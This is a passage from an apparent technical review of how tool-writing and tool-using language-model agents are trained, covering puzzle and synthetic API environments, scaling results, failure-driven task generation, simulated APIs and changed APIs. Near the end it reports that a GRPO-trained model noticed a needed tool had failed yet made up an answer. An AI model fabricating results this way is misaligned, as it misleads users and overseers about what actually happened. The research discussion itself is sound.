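ReTool did best on the seen types and lost the most on the unseen ones. Tam and colleagues conclude that imitation overfits to the problems in the demonstrations. But ReTool differs from SMITH in more than how it learned, since it writes and runs code for up to ten turns and never produces a reusable tool or a schema.

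The distilled version of LATM is a fairer comparison because, like SMITH, it writes reusable tools. SMITH beat it by 14.1 points on the unseen types, but the distilled version did better on questions about images, scoring 56.0% against SMITH's 42.6%.

The size of the drop is also a poor measure of overfitting. LATM lost 19.3 points even though it was not trained, so the unseen puzzles may suit some methods less well. CRAFT, which is also untrained, came within 3.4 points of SMITH on the unseen types, and SMITH's score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. SMITH has a clearer advantage over CRAFT in token use, generating an average of 100 tokens per question compared with 418.

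Puzzles also differ greatly from real APIs. In a puzzle, the question contains everything the tool needs, and a wrong call does no damage. A real API has permissions, request limits, stored data, outages and new versions. SMITH's training raised scores on BFCL from 45.1% to 48.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 43.3% to 55.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model. But BFCL tests how well a model calls functions that somebody else wrote, so these gains aren't evidence of better tool writing.

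### Building environments automatically

Instead of using puzzles, a developer can have a language model write the APIs. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*, do this with GPT-4o in a method called FTRL:

1. People write questions made up of smaller ones, some independent and some that need an earlier answer.
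2. The model describes a tool for each smaller question.
3. It merges tools that overlap.
4. It adds functions, parameters and complex data types, along with tools that the question doesn't need.
5. It turns each description into a Python function that returns the known answer for correct arguments and an error message for incorrect ones.

The known answers let the verifier check each step without a judge. An output with p tool calls that solves q of the smaller questions earns

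R = 2q / (p + 1)

Solving three questions earns a reward of 1.5 with three calls and 0.86 with six. The model made too many calls when Ye and colleagues rewarded only the number of questions solved, and it left tasks unfinished when they rewarded only the share of useful calls.

In one study, researchers trained several models on 2,215 examples. With GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 26.0% to 46.8% on new tasks of the same kind and from 12.0% to 29.7% on ToolHop, a separate benchmark of multi-step questions. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, it improved only from 5.9% to 6.9%. Another model improved from 10.1% to 23.4% on τ-bench.

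Many newer systems add a database to each environment, so that one call can change what a later call returns. *ToolVerse* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that cleans up the schemas, builds a database, generates the functions and writes unit tests for them. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 database-backed environments. Two other systems are EnvScaler and EnvFactory, which Xu and colleagues built. The table combines environment counts from *EnvSched* (2026) with the BFCL percentage scores that Szot and colleagues compare.

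| Training data | Environments | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.5 | 41.3 |
| Agent World Model | 1,000 | 40.8 | 42.3 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 45.0 | 51.9 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| SynthAPI | 64 | 50.5 | 55.6 |

The set with the most environments produced the smallest gain. Environments vary greatly in size. The median SynthAPI app has 144 functions, while EnvFactory's environments have about ten each. Training also differed. SynthAPI's models imitated successful attempts from a much larger dataset, while the other three methods combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The table therefore shows that the number of environments is a poor measure of coverage, but not which data is best.

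### More tools or more tasks

Szot and colleagues tested the question more carefully by varying the number of apps, tasks and databases within one system. Their agents act by writing Python code. They trained 849 models to imitate successful attempts by a stronger model, GLM-5.2, because reinforcement learning for every setting would have cost too much.

With 64 to 512 tasks in total, models learned most when the tasks covered eight apps. From 4,096 tasks upwards, 64 apps were clearly better. Above 4,096 tasks, it was also better to repeat each instruction with four different starting databases than to write more instructions. This fits the `archive_log` example, where a different starting state exposed the fault.

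They summarise the results in a formula:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A · log₂(A · S · D)) · σ(b₀ + b_T · log₂ T)^ν

P is the predicted score, scaled so that 1 is the best observed result. A is the number of apps, S the number of starting databases per instruction, D the amount of data in each database (including irrelevant records), and T the number of tasks per app. The other letters are fitted constants, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Span-KTO. The first factor sets a ceiling, and the second determines how close the model gets to it. According to the formula, writing more tasks for the same apps does not raise the ceiling.

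Szot and colleagues tested the formula on runs with up to 16 times as much computation as those used to fit it. Its average error was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. The new formula has a built-in assumption that doubling the apps is equivalent to doubling the databases. It also comes from a single system, as the researchers acknowledge.

The best mix helped small models most. With 32,768 tasks, it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on AppWorld's harder test set from 38.4% to 45.0%, but a 27-billion-parameter model's score only from 73.8% to 74.1%. Training for four passes over the full dataset, which has 14 times as many tasks, raised the scores to 66.4% and 81.5%, respectively.

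Every SynthAPI task uses a single app, while AppWorld's tasks can combine several, so the models learned to handle some combinations they had never seen in training. *ToolSpace* (2026) reports that the training environments needn't closely resemble the test. On four benchmarks, training on a random half of its environments gave results within 1.7 points of training on a half with more of the relevant ones.

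### Tasks based on the policy's failures

New tasks don't help much if the policy can already solve them. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, describe a method that generates tasks from the policy's own mistakes. It has three parts:

1. The Solver is the policy itself. It attempts customer-service tasks in a simulated shop.
2. The Controller uses a language model to review failed and successful attempts after every 12 batches. It looks for recurring mistakes, such as choosing the wrong version of a product.
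3. The Proposer writes up to ten new tasks that are likely to provoke those mistakes, for instance by including several similar products. It starts from a working sequence of tool calls, so each task has a solution and a reference answer.

On the retail part of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 66.4% of tasks before training. Reinforcement learning on general tasks raised its score to 69.0%, compared with 74.9% for SENTINEL. The gap between the two was larger for a model that had first learned from examples and scored 74.3%. Training on general tasks lowered that model's score to 68.1%, while SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%.

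Training and testing used different customers and orders but the same tools, so the results don't show whether the method helps with new APIs. It is also unclear whether SENTINEL adds new combinations of calls. According to the main text, the Proposer explores the tools to build a new sequence, but according to an appendix, it keeps the failed task's reference calls and rewrites only the customer's side. If the appendix is correct, the new tasks make familiar sequences harder without adding new ones.

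The method also can learn only from failures that occur. Reviews are twelve batches apart, or 1,536 attempts, so a mistake that happens once in 10,000 attempts has a 14% chance of appearing between two reviews. The researchers acknowledge that the method may miss rare situations and suggest adding some deliberately designed stress tests. Wu and colleagues' security tasks, which a model wrote around known weaknesses, are one example.

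### Simulated APIs

The easiest environment to build has no working API. Instead, a language model reads the API's description and invents a plausible reply to each call. Agents can learn a lot this way. In Szot and colleagues' comparison, data from SimSAT, a simulator of this kind, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on AppWorld's harder test set from 14.7% to 58.8%, compared with 66.4% for data from SynthAPI, which runs actual code.

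*Simulate to Generalize* (2026), which describes SimSAT, also measures the simulator's mistakes. In 1,000 successful attempts with 26,716 calls, a language-model judge rated 96.0% of the replies as valid. When a reply depended on an earlier change to the data, only 88.7% were valid and consistent with that change. An attempt has about 27 calls on average. If the errors were independent, the probability that every reply in an attempt was valid would be

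0.96^27 ≈ 0.33

The errors probably cluster in some attempts, in which case more than a third are free of them.

Simulators are particularly weak at reproducing error messages. *Gecko* (2026) criticises an earlier simulator for answering invalid calls that a real server would reject. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a baseline simulator returned generic errors instead of the server's own error codes. An agent trained on such replies has little reason to write tools that check their arguments or handle specific errors.

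A simulator can also replay real replies. *Firefly* (2026) describes a system that records calls to real APIs and looks up the agent's calls in the recordings. Exact copies made up 78.9% of the replies. If a call differs from a recorded one only in a small detail, a language model adapts the recorded reply. If every recorded call that the lookup finds differs in meaning from the agent's call, the simulator returns an error. The replies are more realistic, but an agent that tries a valid, unrecorded call learns that the call doesn't work.

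### Unfamiliar and changed APIs

Training on one set of tools can make a model worse with others. Gao and colleagues tested several methods on TMDB, a benchmark that is based on a real film database and was not part of their training data. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 69% before this training and only 56% to 68% after training with each of four existing methods, including FTRL, although all four improved its results on ToolHop. When trained instead to make trial calls first, the model scored 86% on TMDB. The same training helped a newer 8-billion-parameter model much less, raising its score from 79% to 82%.

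Even an API that the training data covers can change later. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by imitation and, separately, by GRPO, then altered its tools. They used a sandbox because changes in real APIs are hard to control, so their results are only indirect evidence about those changes.

The model trained with GRPO did fairly well when a tool had a new name or followed a new rule, such as multiplying by 0.1 instead of 0.5. The imitation-trained model often used the old name or rule. Both did much worse when the order of two calls was reversed, often keeping the order they had learned even though the documentation stated the new one.

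More varied training data reduced these problems for models trained by imitation. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the examples by renaming tools, inserting unexpected replies and making some tasks impossible. The accuracy loss with reversed calls fell from 28.0 points to 9.8. When a necessary tool failed permanently, the model correctly refused to answer in 99.6% of cases, up from 0.2%.

Some of what the model learned carried over to other problems. Training on examples with only the names and descriptions altered reduced the loss caused by reversed calls to 10.6 points, even though those examples kept the original call order. But it raised correct refusals to only 2.1%. The model didn't learn to refuse unless its training included impossible tasks.

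### General habits or checks at run time

One view is that broad data can teach general habits of tool writing, such as reading the documentation, checking each reply and reporting errors. A programmer doesn't need to have seen every combination of functions, and a policy might not either. The transfer from single-app training to AppWorld supports this view, as do SMITH's results on unseen puzzles.

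The opposing view is that rare combinations will remain unsafe however broad the data is. High average scores can coexist with many failures. SENTINEL's model solved 74.9% of tasks on a single try, but the probability of solving a task three times out of three was only 51.2%. Training is also unlikely to include a particular rare case. If a dangerous combination comes up in one task in a million, the probability that 100,000 training tasks include it is

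1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

Users would still meet it sooner or later, and there may be thousands of such combinations.

The two views are compatible, because the first is about typical performance and the second is about rare harm. They differ most on whether a policy will recognise an unfamiliar situation and stop. Lv and colleagues' results are discouraging, because their GRPO-trained model often noticed that a necessary tool had failed but made up an answer anyway. They attribute this to training only on solvable problems. Training tasks for tool writers could therefore include some where the correct behaviour is to return an error.

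A run-time check can work even when the policy doesn't recognise the problem. A rule against overwriting existing files would stop the second `archive_log` call in any script, whether or not the training data included that sequence. Another check could compare an API's current schema with the one the agent used when it wrote the tool, and stop the tool if they differ. That would catch a renamed parameter, but not a change in a function's behaviour that left its schema the same.
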